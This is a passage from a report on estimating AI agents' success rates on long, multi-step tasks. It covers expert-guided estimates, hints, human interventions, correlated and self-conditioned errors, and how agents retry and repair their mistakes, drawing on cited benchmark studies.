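The other assumption is that all useful actions leave the agent equally well placed. The expert continues from the best one, so the counts at later steps come from an unusually good run. In the example with A and B, the expert would count 5% of actions as useful, continue from B and find that every later action works, so the estimate would be 5% instead of 3%. The researchers expected this error to make estimates too high, as it does here. It could offset the first error, but nobody can say by how much on a new task.

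### Results on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tested expert best-of-N on the ten tasks they had used to test milestones. They made three guided runs per task, with 16 proposals at each step, and compared the estimates with the share of 100 unaided runs that reached the right answer. The table also gives results for the Expert Completion Ratio, from three runs with ten proposals at each step.

| Task | Measured rate, final answer only | Expert best-of-N | Expert Completion Ratio |
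|---|---|---|---|
| agent_script | 3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| marathon_pace | 25% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| fibonacci_square | 29% | 1.7% | 36.6% |
| debugging_program | 40% | 5.0% | 29.8% |
| secret_santa | 48% | 1.7% | 36.4% |
| collatz_sequence | 76% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| scavenger_hunt | 79% | 0.4% | 36.7% |
| freon_volume | 91% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| food_sales | 95% | 5.5% | 69.6% |
| double_then_double | 96% | 0.4% | 98.4% |

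Expert best-of-N gave estimates that were too low on every task, averaging 3% against a measured average of 58%. Højmark and colleagues excluded guided runs that failed, because a probability of zero corresponds to infinitely many bits. Including those runs would have lowered the estimates further.

The clearest case is double_then_double, in which the agent submits the number 1, doubles it, submits the result and so on through eight milestones. The agent completed the task 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%. The one-bit minimum can account for the whole error, since eight first-place choices would give an estimate of 1/2^8, or 0.39%.

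The estimates also failed to rank the tasks by difficulty. The hardest task, agent_script, got a higher estimate than scavenger_hunt, freon_volume and double_then_double, which agents completed between 79% and 96% of the time. So an evaluator couldn't have used the number of bits even to tell which of these tasks the agents were good at.

The Expert Completion Ratio did much better, with an average estimate of 41%. On double_then_double it gave 98.4%, exactly what eight steps with ten useful actions out of ten would produce. Its estimates were still too low on eight of the ten tasks, and on freon_volume it estimated 24% against a measured 91%. Its typical error was 20 percentage points when only the final answer counted, but 8 points under the strict grading that also required every milestone. The expert may have given credit mainly to actions on the expected route, which would give the method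 the same weakness as milestones. The milestone estimates were closer than the Expert Completion Ratio under both kinds of grading.

The test was small, with three guided runs per task, and success rates were mostly high. The researchers planned to test harder tasks, but no such test appears to have followed. Højmark and colleagues instead recommend exploring other rare-event methods, such as weighted ensemble sampling, which follows many partial runs at once and tracks how much each should count.

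Both methods also require a lot of expert time. With a limit of 30 messages per run, three runs of the Expert Completion Ratio can require 900 judgements for one task, and another expert might judge differently. The January 2026 version of *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* no longer includes expert best-of-N because the code for that method was broken, and the maintainers invited others to repair it.

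If an expert can't find a useful action among the agent's proposals, the DeepMind researchers use a golden solution and calculate the probability that the model would write it word for word. For a solution of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, the result is about one in 10^23. This is a true lower bound on the model's chance of solving the task, but it leaves out every other solution, including the same one in slightly different words.

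### Hints

A cheaper form of help is to tell the agent the result of a difficult step. Suppose an agent completes a task 2% of the time, and 20% of the time when the evaluator supplies the result of step j. Write the unaided success rate as the chance of passing everything before step j, times the chance at step j, times the chance of passing everything after it. The hint replaces the middle factor with 1 and leaves the others alone, so

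chance at step j = 2% / 20% = 10%

This holds only if the hint replaces exactly that step and changes nothing else. Suppose the true chance at step j is 40%. A hint that only replaced the step would raise success from 2% to 5%. If the hint also reveals the general approach and so doubles the agent's chance of finishing the later steps, success rises to 10% and the implied chance at step j is 20%, which is too low. If the hint distracts the agent and halves that chance, success rises only to 2.5% and the implied chance is 80%, which is too high. An agent that is given an answer may also miss something it would have learned while looking for it, such as the contents of the files it would have searched.

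The calculation also needs the unaided success rate, which the evaluator lacks on a very hard task. With 2 successes in 100 unaided runs and 20 in 100 runs with the hint, the implied success rate on step j is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 42%. The evaluator can get a more useful estimate by measuring step j separately and multiplying its success rate by the success rate with the hint, which gives the unaided rate for the whole task. This amounts to a milestone estimate and needs the same assumptions.

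Longer hints don't always help more. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave a model increasingly long pieces of worked reasoning and recorded how much it needed to solve each problem. Once the model had succeeded with one hint, it kept succeeding with every longer hint on only 25–32% of problems. Some of the failures with longer hints would happen by chance with any model that solves a problem only part of the time, but the researchers also attribute them to extra reasoning that distracted the model. They found that a few pivotal pieces of reasoning mattered far more than the total amount, which makes it hard to treat each hint as replacing one step.

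Cybersecurity benchmarks offer this kind of guidance in a more structured form. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested agents based on eight models on 40 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a competitor exploits a weakness in a system to find a secret string, the flag. In the unguided mode, the agent gets only the task. In the other mode, it also gets a series of questions that lead up to the flag, and it receives two scores. Subtask-guided performance counts only the final question, while subtask performance is the share of all the questions it answers correctly. Since the final question asks for the flag, subtask-guided performance can be compared with the unguided result.

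The paper's own example shows why the comparison doesn't isolate a step. GPT-4o gave the wrong answer to the second question, which was to identify the file containing a particular vulnerability. The third question, about an operator in that file, included the file's name and so gave GPT-4o the answer it had missed. GPT-4o answered this question and the remaining ones correctly and found the flag, so it scored 1 on subtask-guided performance and four fifths on subtask performance. Each question also has its own limit on the number of actions, so the guided agent can get more attempts in total. The ratio of the two success rates therefore reflects both the information in the questions and any extra attempts.

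Models from 2026 still benefit from hints. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 255 puzzles, 40 of which came with hints from the people who posted them. Without the hints, GPT-6.1 Sol's score on those 40 puzzles fell by 10.5 percentage points and Opus 5.5's by 15. Nearly all of the loss was on puzzles with two or more hints, where the scores fell by 23.5 and 26.3 points.

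The other 215 puzzles had no hints, so any change in their results was noise. Their overall scores moved by at most 1.4 points, but between 9 and 13 puzzles changed in each direction. At that rate, chance alone would typically move the score on 40 puzzles by about five points, so the effect of the hints is probably real but its size is uncertain. Estimating step probabilities also requires the scores with and without hints, not just the difference between them. A fall from 20% to 10% implies a one-in-two chance of completing the hinted steps unaided, whereas a fall from 90% to 80% implies a chance of almost nine in ten.

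### Counting interventions

Outside benchmarks, people help agents whenever they see a need. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. Another agent classified the sessions, and the analysis left out those with unclear outcomes.

The number of successes that involved an intervention is a poor measure of how much the help mattered, since one intervention might be a reminder to continue and another might supply the main idea. But it does limit what the unaided success rate could be. Suppose agents succeed on 40% of tasks with help available, and 55% of those successes involved an intervention. The other 45% of the successes, or 18% of all tasks, needed no help. If help never causes a failure, the unaided rate is between 18% and 40%. The exact rate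 depends on how many of the assisted runs would have succeeded anyway, which an evaluator can estimate only by randomly withholding help from some runs that would otherwise receive it.

From March to October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents roughly doubled on two-to-four-hour tasks and nearly tripled on four-to-eight-hour ones. OpenAI describes the agents as completing the tasks on their own, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, also reports that they had no human help. But OpenAI warned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026), that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. A fall in the number of interventions could have the same cause, if people learned to delegate work that agents can do alone.

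Giving everyone the same task avoids this problem. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes it much more plausible that the model caused the difference. But the study measures how much human work the better model saves, and a model can save half the work on a task without being able to do the task alone.

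### Whether needing less help predicts success

Researchers measure how much help agents need on a task that none can complete so that they get a warning before one can. There seems to be no published test of whether such a warning works. OpenAI gave its intervention figure for six months as a whole, and METR compared two models on one task. Neither result shows whether agents needed less help before they succeeded more often without help on the same tasks.

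The ten-task experiment doesn't settle the question either. It showed that bits of help poorly predict which of several tasks an agent can do, largely because longer tasks require more bits. But when two agents take the same number of steps through the same task, both need at least one bit per step, so their minimum is the same. If one agent needs 30 bits for 15 steps and the other needs 22, the help beyond the 15-bit minimum falls from 15 bits to 7. That drop might be a useful sign of progress, even though 2^(−22) would be a useless estimate of the second agent's success rate.

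To test this, evaluators would have to choose a fixed set of tasks that current agents always fail, and record how much help each new model needs on them, using the same experts and rules. They would then wait until some model completed some of the tasks alone. If help is a good predictor, those tasks should be the ones on which earlier models had needed the least help beyond the minimum, or on which the need had fallen fastest. They would also have to keep running the tasks without help to know when unaided success first became possible.

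## When errors at different steps are related

Suppose an evaluator knows only that an agent gets each of ten steps right in 90% of runs. If the same tenth of runs fail at every step, the other 90% succeed from start to finish. If the failures never overlap, so that each run fails at exactly one step, no run succeeds. These step rates are therefore consistent with any end-to-end success rate from 0 to 90%. Multiplying them gives 35%, which is correct if the steps are independent but may be wrong otherwise.

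For steps with separate success rates pᵢ, each counted over all runs whatever happened at the other steps, the end-to-end success rate P must satisfy

max(0, 1 − sum of (1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P ≤ smallest pᵢ

The upper bound holds because an agent can't complete the task more often than it passes the hardest step. The lower bound is the worst case, in which every failure happens in a different run, so the failure rates add up.

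| Task | Lowest possible rate | Product | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps at 99% | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |
| 10 steps at 90% | 0 | 35% | 90% |
| 100 steps at 99% | 0 | 37% | 99% |
| 4 steps at 10% | 0 | 0.01% | 10% |

When success at each step is nearly certain, the true success rate can only fall in a narrow range, and the product of the step rates is near the bottom of it. But if each step is hard, as in many tests of dangerous capabilities, the true rate can be a thousand times the product. For the same reason, forty failures spread over four milestones support an upper limit no lower than about 9% if the evaluator assumes nothing about how errors are related.

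*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates the problem with a coin toss. If step 1 succeeds on heads and step 2 succeeds on tails of the same toss, each step succeeds half the time. Multiplying the two rates gives a 1/4 chance of passing both steps, but the agent never does. If both steps succeed on heads, each step still succeeds half the time, but the agent passes both half the time. Knowing each step's exact success rate isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

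Measuring how often the agent passes pairs of steps helps narrow the forecast. If the agent passes both of the first two steps in only 82% of runs, the highest possible success rate for the ten-step task falls from 90% to 82%.

### Shared causes

Runs of the same agent can differ in ways that affect every step. In one run the agent may understand the instructions well, and in another it may start from a misreading. Suppose that half of an agent's runs have a step accuracy of 0.99 and the other half 0.81, with independent errors within each run. The average step accuracy is 0.90, but the success rate on ten steps is

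0.5 × 0.99^10 + 0.5 × 0.81^10 = 0.452 + 0.061 = 0.513

compared with 35% for 0.9^10. The good runs gain more from their higher accuracy than the bad runs lose from their lower accuracy. Over 100 steps the good runs alone give a success rate of 18%, while 0.9^100 is about one in 38,000.

The same mixture makes the hazard rate appear to fall with length. The agent fails the first step in 10% of runs, and most of those are bad runs. The remaining runs are therefore better on average, and a smaller share of them fails at the next step.

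| Step | Good runs among those with no failure so far | Chance of failing this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 69% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 86% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 98% | 1.4% |

No individual run becomes more reliable. Ord mentioned a similar effect for mixtures of easy and hard tasks in a footnote to his first essay on METR's results.

The right forecast for a single task depends on whether the shared cause varies between runs or between tasks. If it varies between runs, 51% is the right forecast for every ten-step task of this kind. If it varies between tasks, the agent completes half of them 90% of the time and the other half 12% of the time, so 51% is wrong for every task. An evaluator concerned with one dangerous task then needs to know which half it is in.

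In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long workflows in which agents call software services, GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments it attempted separately. That predicts a success rate of about 35% on a chain of 20, but the measured rate was 72.7%. The prediction used separate pass rates for each simulated environment, so differences in difficulty between environments don't explain the gap. *APIFlow-Bench* attributes it partly to correlated competence, since a model that handles the early segments of an environment tends to handle the later ones too. But the benchmark also grades chains more leniently than separate segments, checking only the final result and the earlier results that later segments depend on. Some chains could therefore pass with a mistake that would have failed a separate segment, and the published figures don't show how much of the gap this explains.

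*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that positively correlated errors make success fall faster than the product. Two steps are enough to find the mistake. If each step fails with probability ε and both fail together with probability ε² + c, the chance of passing both is

1 − 2ε + ε² + c = (1 − ε)² + c

so a positive correlation raises the success rate. Correlation does increase the spread in the number of failed steps. But if the average number of failures stays the same, a few runs with many failures usually leave more runs with none.

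### One hidden factor

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an extreme example. A task has two milestones, the agent keeps its progress after a failure, and each campaign allows two attempts. A hidden factor makes every attempt succeed in a share r of campaigns and every attempt fail in the rest.

An evaluator who tests each milestone in fresh campaigns correctly measures a success rate of r for each. She multiplies the two rates and estimates that the agent completes the task with probability r², but the true probability is r. If r is 1%, the true rate is 100 times her estimate.

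The example shows why a certificate for a campaign needs a limit on the success rate after every possible history. The agent's average success rate at the second milestone is no higher than the rate estimated from the test. But the agent always passes the second milestone after passing the first, which is the only history in which the second milestone matters.

The error can reverse in longer campaigns. If r is 10% and attempts are independent, the chance of passing both milestones is 1% in two attempts, 8% in five and 11% in six. With the hidden factor, that chance stays at 10% however long the campaign lasts, because an agent that fails once will keep failing. An evaluator who assumes independence therefore overestimates the risk from a single campaign of six or more attempts.

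The same problem arises in reliability engineering. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Bishop and Povyakalo about systems that fail only when every component fails. If component failures may be related in any way, testing the components separately gives no better guarantee than testing the whole system. An agent's success at a milestone corresponds to a component failure, because the dangerous outcome requires success at every milestone.

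### When the product is too high

The product is too high when success at one step makes success at another less likely. A shared limit on time or messages can have this effect. Suppose an agent has 30 messages for two steps, and each step takes 10 messages half the time and 20 the other half. If the evaluator gives the agent a new limit of 30 messages for each step, it always passes both, and the product is 100%. In complete runs, the agent needs 40 messages a quarter of the time and runs out, so the true success rate is 75%.

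More often, the product is too high because the evaluator measured the steps under easier conditions than the agent faces late in a run. By then, the context (the text the model reads before it acts) is longer and may contain the agent's own mistakes.

In 2025, Sinha and colleagues separated these two influences with their running-sum task, in which a model looks up the value of each word it is given and adds it to a total. They supplied the plan and the knowledge, so the task tested only whether a model could keep carrying out an easy procedure.

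The best model without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B, was nearly perfect on the first step but fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. Over long runs, the models found it easy to look up values or to add pairs of numbers. They struggled mainly with keeping a total up to date while doing both.

Sinha and colleagues also graded each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An early error therefore didn't by itself make later turns count as wrong, but per-turn accuracy still fell as runs went on.

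To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. If the history contains no errors, any fall in accuracy from the first turn must come from the length of the context. Very large models, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect under this condition. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, even in these large models. Sinha and colleagues use the term "self-conditioning" for a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. Because they chose the errors themselves, a difference in difficulty between runs can't explain the result.

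Thinking models, which reason at length before they answer, did not show the effect. When the researchers turned on thinking in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right instead of continuing the pattern in the text, or that earlier turns may have influenced the models less because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context. Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only on tasks that don't require older information.

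The researchers also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled it, for example because the agent kept rewording the same unsuccessful search. This is much weaker evidence than the experiment, because they read only failed runs and, as they acknowledge, judging whether a step is correct is subjective on such tasks.

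### What self-conditioning does to a forecast

Self-conditioning can also make the product too low. Suppose an agent has a step accuracy of 99% until its first mistake and 70% afterwards. If any mistake is fatal on a 50-step task, only the accuracy before the first mistake matters, and the agent succeeds 0.99^50 of the time, or 61%. An evaluator who lets failed runs continue and grades every step finds an average accuracy of 92.9% and forecasts a success rate of 0.929^50, or 2.5%. This forecast is too low because the average counts the many mistakes made after runs had already failed.

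Now suppose the task tolerates up to two wrong steps. If the evaluator measures 99% accuracy in clean contexts and assumes independent errors, she forecasts 98.6% success. The actual rate is 65%, because the first mistake usually leads to several more. So whether the forecast is too high or too low depends on where she measured step accuracy and whether a single mistake ends the task.

Late steps can also be harder for reasons unrelated to earlier mistakes. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, without thinking, a 400-step bookkeeping task that included recognizing records that had appeared before. The hazard rate for recognizing these records was 0.19% per step in the first half and 1.1% in the second. At the early rate, the model would have a 47% chance of completing all 400 steps without such an error. With the measured rate for each half, the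 chance is about 7%.

Much of the rise in errors came from harder repeats in the second half, where some records repeated ones from 150 or 300 steps earlier. Such repeats could not occur near the start. The rest of the rise came from new records that the model wrongly reported as old. The model did not get worse at spotting repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier, missing 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. An evaluator who tests only short runs will not see the harder repeats.

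### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the planted-error experiment on the leading models of 2026. Related experiments suggest that thinking reduces the influence of earlier errors but doesn't always remove it.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked reasoning models to solve a problem after reading one or two incorrect solutions to it. On a set of hard questions from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B scored 65% with no earlier solution, 41% with one wrong solution and 30% with two. Qwen3-32B is one of the models that Sinha and colleagues found to be immune with thinking turned on.

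Stronger models lost much less. Across four sets of competition problems, the effect of one wrong solution on GPT-5's score ranged from a gain of 1 percentage point to a loss of 6. Gemini 3 Pro never lost more than 4 points, even with two wrong solutions. Each set had only 10 to 21 problems, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

The two experiments differ in what the model has to do after the error. In the running-sum task, it gets a new word at every turn and can do the next addition without repeating its last mistake. Cheng and colleagues had the model try the same problem with another model's failed attempt in the prompt, which resembles an agent stuck on one step. Most models did worse even when the prompt labeled the attempt as wrong, and on a number puzzle their new solutions resembled the failed one.

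A model's performance without mistakes in the context is also a poor guide to its performance with them. *Pigeonholing* (2026) measured how often models solved each problem with and without mistakes in the context, over 50 attempts per problem. On spatial reasoning problems with two earlier mistakes, the rank correlation between the two success rates was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for the older GPT-4.1. So an evaluator can't assume that the steps an agent passes most reliably from a clean start are also the ones it will pass after a mistake.

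An error can also persist without causing new ones. Serval changed one of Qwen3-8B's entries so that its count of records was ten too high. The model then added one correctly at each step, but the count stayed ten too high in all 20 runs. A test of step accuracy would mark every step after the planted error as correct, even though the final count is wrong. When Serval put the correct count before every message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

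### Errors at a few hard points

Errors can also cluster at particular places in a task. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose this as a reply to the argument that small errors per token doom long outputs. They divide a text of n tokens into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or settle something important, and n − k others that the surrounding text largely determines. The chance that the whole text is correct is then

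P ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key and e_non are the error rates of the two kinds. If e_non is close to zero, reliability depends mostly on how many key tokens there are. Arbuzov and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 9% of tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context, and attacks that reversed a model's decision by changing 5–10% of the tokens.

Suppose a 100-step task has five hard steps with a success rate of 80% each and 95 easy ones at 99.9%. The agent completes the task 30% of the time. The average step accuracy of 98.9% gives a similar forecast, 33%. But if the task becomes twice as long and all the new steps are easy, the true rate falls only to 27%, while the forecast from the average falls to 11%. If the hard and easy steps both double, the true rate is 9%. To extrapolate from short tasks to long ones, the evaluator therefore needs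 to know how the number of hard steps grows with task length.

Arbuzov and colleagues consider three ways the number of hard points, k, could change with task length, n. If k stops growing, extra length eventually has almost no effect on success. If k grows with the logarithm of n, success falls as a power of length. If k grows with the square root of n, success follows a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.5, a little below the values Hamilton estimated from METR's data. Hard points that become rarer as tasks get longer could also explain the falling hazard.

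Arbuzov and colleagues assembled this argument from other people's results. As they acknowledge, nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The three growth patterns are hypotheses, and a token that depends on distant context is not necessarily one that a model tends to get wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues leave the connection between tokens and an agent's steps to future work.

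*Embodied First Exam* (2026) provides more direct evidence from agents. It tested agents that control robots on multi-stage tasks in two settings. Among tasks with a single most common failure stage in each setting, 81% had the same one in both, compared with an expected 49% if failures in the two settings were unrelated. This agreement is partly because agents often failed at the first stage. Without the tasks where the first stage was the most common failure in both settings, the agreement was 57%, compared with 9% expected by chance.

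Grading steps as they happen can miss some hard points. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on decisions in long tasks and found that errors concentrated on choices whose consequences lay far ahead. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting lowered its accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the evidence needed to make such choices appears only in the later work. An evaluator who grades such a choice immediately may mark it correct, then record the resulting failure many steps later as a separate error.

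### Checks an evaluator can run

A direct check is to compare conditional success probabilities with separate rates. Suppose that 40 of 100 complete runs pass step 1, and 24 of those 40 also pass step 2, so the conditional success probability at step 2 is 60%. If the agent passes step 2 in only 35 of 100 runs started from a prepared situation, the difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Multiplying the separate rates predicts that 14% of runs will pass both steps, but the measured rate is 24%.

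The gap could mean that the runs that passed step 1 were better runs, or that they left the agent in a better situation than the one the evaluator had prepared. She can investigate by copying the files from those runs and starting fresh runs from them with no history. If the agent still passes step 2 about 60% of the time, the advantage came from the files. If it falls back to 35%, the advantage came from something the fresh runs lack, such as the agent's understanding of the task. When nobody has seen the agent reach the late steps, she can check only the early ones or an easier version of the task.

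A forecaster can also check whether an error is more likely after another error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) defines a stickiness ratio, the chance of an error after an incorrect step divided by the chance of an error after a correct one. Independent steps with equal accuracy give a ratio of 1. A higher ratio shows that errors are related, but it doesn't show that one causes the next. In the mixture of runs with accuracies of 0.99 and 0.81, an error follows an error 18% of the time and follows a correct step 9% of the time. The ratio is 2, although no error in that example affects later steps.

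*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that file edits by a coding agent based on GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Difficult files could explain much of that drop. In repeated runs on Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark, a call that departed from the standard sequence raised the chance that the next call would also depart by 22.7 percentage points. This comparison controls for the model and the task, so it is stronger evidence that one error makes another more likely, but some departures may be valid alternative routes rather than errors.

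Comparing runs of the same task removes differences in difficulty between tasks. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of 19 coding agents, found opposite relationships between run length and success when it pooled runs and when it compared them within tasks. But runs of the same task can still differ, so a high ratio within a task doesn't establish a cause either. The ratio also depends on the grader correctly identifying the first error. On the longest quarter of agents' runs in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), language models' accuracy at finding the first error dropped more than their accuracy at grading steps in general.

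Repeating each task shows whether a shared cause of errors varies between tasks or between runs of the same task. In the mixture example, the average success rate on ten-step tasks is 51% either way. If the cause varies between runs, an agent that tries each task ten times will succeed every time on about one task in 800 and fail every time on about one in 1,300. If it varies between tasks, the agent will succeed every time on 18% of them and fail every time on 14%. METR's results suggest that it varies between tasks, since GPT-5 either always passed or always failed about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon. With this pattern, the average over the suite is a poor forecast for a single task.

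To test whether an error causes later ones, the evaluator has to change the starting state. She can restore the same saved state many times, plant an error in some copies, and compare how the agent continues with and without it. She has to decide whether to put the error in the history the agent reads, the files and databases it works on, or both.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday applications. They stopped each run just after the agent had changed a database, then separately varied whether the database kept the change and whether the message in the agent's history reported success or failure.

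| Database | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 28% | 45% |
| Change present | 49% | 38% |

The percentages are success rates on the whole task. In both rows, the models did better when the message was true. On another benchmark, Pakhomov and colleagues started from states in which an agent had saved a wrong value. When they added a truthful note about the error, 66% of the next few values ended up correct, compared with 51% when they added a neutral note. When they rewrote the history to show that the agent had saved the correct value, but left the wrong one in place, the share fell from 50% to 44%.

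Prepared milestones can contain the same kind of mismatch. An evaluator might install wallet software for the agent but leave a history in which the installation failed, or write a clean history but forget to make one of the changes it describes. In the AppWorld experiment, a false report of success cut the success rate from 45% to 28%. If a mismatch caused the same proportional loss at each of four milestones, the product would be too low by a factor of almost seven.

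## Retries and recovery from mistakes

Most of the formulas so far treat a wrong step as final. In practice, an agent that breaks a program may read the error message, fix the line and carry on. Let p be the chance that the agent gets a step right at the first try, and let r be the share of its errors that it catches and fixes before they spoil the run. Its effective step accuracy is then

p + (1 − p) × r

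If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.95 and never repairs its errors, it completes a 50-step task 8% of the time. If it repairs 80% of its errors, its effective accuracy per step is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99, and it completes the task 60% of the time.

If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p and repairs a fraction r of its errors, its error rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p) × (1 − r). Raising r from 80% to 90% halves the share of errors left unrepaired, which doubles the length of task the agent can complete half the time. Raising r from 90% to 95% doubles that length again.

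| Share of errors repaired | Effective step accuracy | Success on 50 steps | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 8% | 14 |
| 50% | 97.5% | 28% | 27 |
| 80% | 99% | 60% | 69 |
| 90% | 99.5% | 78% | 138 |
| 95% | 99.75% | 88% | 277 |

An agent that checks its work can also turn correct steps into wrong ones. If it does this to a share f of its correct steps, its effective accuracy is p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × r, where p is its accuracy before checking and r is the share of wrong steps it corrects. With p = 0.95, r = 0.8 and f = 2%, effective accuracy is 97.1%, and success on 50 steps is 23%, compared with 60% if f were zero. With the same p and r, checking lowers accuracy once f passes about 4%.

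### Several tries at one step

If the agent can try a step up to m times, each try succeeds independently with probability p, and it can tell when it has succeeded, its chance of passing the step is

1 − (1 − p)^m

Retries make the most difference on hard steps. An agent that passes each of three milestones 10% of the time completes the whole task once in 1,000 runs if it gets one try at each. With ten tries at each, it passes a milestone 65% of the time and completes the task 28% of the time. (These are tries within one run. A campaign of separate runs follows different arithmetic, which depends on what a failure erases.)

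Retries help less when the same cause can make all of them fail. Suppose an agent passes a step half the time on average. If its tries are independent, it will pass within five tries 97% of the time. But suppose the step is easy in half of runs, with a 90% chance of success per try, and hard in the other half, with a 10% chance. The agent will then pass within five tries almost always in the easy runs and 41% of the time in the hard ones, or 70% overall. After one failure, the agent is probably in a hard run, and its chance of passing on the next try is 18% instead of 50%.

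So related errors lower the success rate when one try is enough, although they raise it when every step must succeed. A failed try can also make the next one worse, through self-conditioning, or better, if the agent learns from the failure.

### What recovery needs

To repair an error, an agent has to notice it, be able to undo it, and have enough budget left to redo the work. The repair rate r is the product of these three conditional probabilities, like the success rate of a three-step task. If the agent notices 90% of its errors, can undo 90% of those, and has the budget to finish 90% of those repairs, r is about 73%.

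Writing code with a good set of tests meets all three conditions. A failing test reveals the error, version control restores the old file, and another edit takes little effort. By contrast, an agent that emails a newsletter with the wrong date to 5,000 subscribers may notice within seconds and can send a correction, but it can't take the email back.

Irreversible steps limit how often an agent can succeed. If ten of the 50 steps in the earlier example allow no repair, the agent completes the task 40% of the time instead of 60%. Even if it repaired every error on the other 40 steps, its success rate could not exceed 0.95^10, or about 60%. An irreversible error can be harmless in itself, such as declaring a task finished too early. *OS-SPEAR* (2026), which presents a toolkit for testing agents that operate computers and phones, found that one model had a step success rate about 10% higher than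 another's but completed fewer tasks, because models of this kind tended to fail at critical steps such as this one.

Some errors are easy to undo but hard to notice. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-task research, cites a well-known finding that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without an outside check, and sometimes make it worse. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured how much a check helps by letting models submit answers repeatedly and telling them either whether each answer was correct or only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, further submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when models were told whether their answers were correct, and by 9.3 points when they weren't.

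The 9.3-point figure is generous because McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any submission was right, even if the model couldn't identify which one. When they graded only the first or last submission from models that received no feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Success rates did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software tasks, where models kept their correct solutions.

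Engineers can make more errors reversible. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves matching checkpoints of an agent's context and its environment, so the agent can return to an earlier checkpoint and keep what it learned from the failed attempt. This raised success rates on long engineering assignments. Saving the two together matters because, as Pakhomov and colleagues found, an agent does worse when its history contradicts the state of its files.

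Even an agent that notices and can undo every failure needs enough tries to repeat the steps it fails. Suppose a task has ten steps and each try at a step has a 50% chance of success. With ten tries in total, the agent completes the task in one of every 1,024 runs on average. Its chance of success rises to 15% with 15 tries, 59% with 20 and 98% with 30. The same limit on tries hurts longer tasks more. If the task has twenty such steps, 30 tries give the agent only a 5% chance of completing it.

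Agents are not good at judging how much budget they will need. *BAGEN* (2026) tested twenty combinations of model and environment, and in all of them the agents underestimated their remaining needs more often than they overestimated them. More budget also can't make up for an error the agent never notices. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that on one benchmark of security investigations, agents often used extra budget on more searches after they had already missed the key piece of evidence.

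### How often agents repair their own errors

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) report the most direct measurements in *When to Intervene?*. They collected 1,259 recorded runs of agents doing desktop and web tasks, and marked where each error began and whether the agent later resolved it without help. Two language models labelled the errors separately, and three researchers checked every label.

Agents repaired 54.8% of 1,202 errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% of 201 errors on web tasks. Different agents did the two sets of tasks, so the gap doesn't show that web errors are harder to repair. The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but one repair took 78. When agents recognized an error, they usually did so within about a step, but the time they needed to correct it varied much more.

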